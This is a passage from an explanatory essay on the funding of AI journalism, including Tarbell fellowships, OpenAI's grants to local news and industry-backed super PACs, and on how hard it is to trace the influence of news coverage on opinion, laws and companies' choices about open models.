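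Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that the centre "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles" and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting without addressing its findings. Coefficient Giving also said it had no part in coverage decisions. Tarbell says on its website that it chooses applicants for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani, who noted that some of the fellows' work had been positive about AI or critical of Anthropic.

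Harsher critics treat the funding itself as proof. The newsletter Dossier put a price on each article in its headline, *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*. But that figure can't show that an editor would have rejected the articles without the money, or that a reporter on an ordinary salary would have written them differently. A donor can also influence coverage without editing any articles, by paying for more reporters on one subject than a newsroom would otherwise hire. Tani thought editors should be wary of the arrangement for this sort of reason, even though the fellows had produced legitimate scoops. Semafor, Tani's own employer, had briefly taken on a fellow and ended the agreement without publishing anything by that person.

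OpenAI pays for journalism too. In 2023 it announced a $5 million partnership with the American Journalism Project, which supports nonprofit local news, and renewed the commitment in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program* (2024) describes another programme for big-city newspapers, backed by OpenAI and Microsoft. Most of the projects use AI for work such as selling advertisements, analysing data and translating articles.

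That money is less directly tied to coverage than a fellow's salary, because it doesn't pay anyone to report on AI. But it comes from a company that newspapers are supposed to scrutinise, and a paper that builds its advertising business on OpenAI's tools may not want to antagonise OpenAI. Readers need to know about the money in both cases, though neither includes evidence that a funder altered a story.

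The money behind the case for openness is harder to measure. Companies make much of that case through their own staff, as they did in the July 2026 letter, and no foundation publishes a grant record for such work. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* (2026), an extract from a longer article, describes super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) with Silicon Valley backing that want few restrictions on the industry. A company that sells only closed models could share that aim, so this spending doesn't show how much money supports openness.

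The same article reports that AI safety groups were recruiting online video creators to spread their warnings. It then says that "most AI experts" see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to all of humanity. The surveys of experts included no question that specific, and most respondents in Field's survey thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

### From a news story to a decision

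It is still mostly guesswork whether coverage of open models has changed a vote, a law or a company's decision to publish. Even the general link between news and opinion is uncertain. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general and worried most about unintended consequences. This fits the media's growing attention to AI's dangers, but the researchers left it to future studies to test whether media exposure causes the negative views. People who already worry about AI may also seek out news about its dangers.

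The effect of coverage on laws is even harder to measure, because reporters write more about open models when politicians are already arguing about them. A rise in coverage before a vote could be a cause of the vote or a result of the debate. The best evidence would come from tracing particular claims through hearings, letters and reports. For example, the senators who wrote to Meta in 2023 cited their sources in footnotes.

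Companies rarely leave a public record of which commentary influenced them. The link between Scott Alexander's essay and OpenAI's retreat from openness became public only through a lawsuit. The essay was a blog post, so a study limited to newspapers would have missed it.
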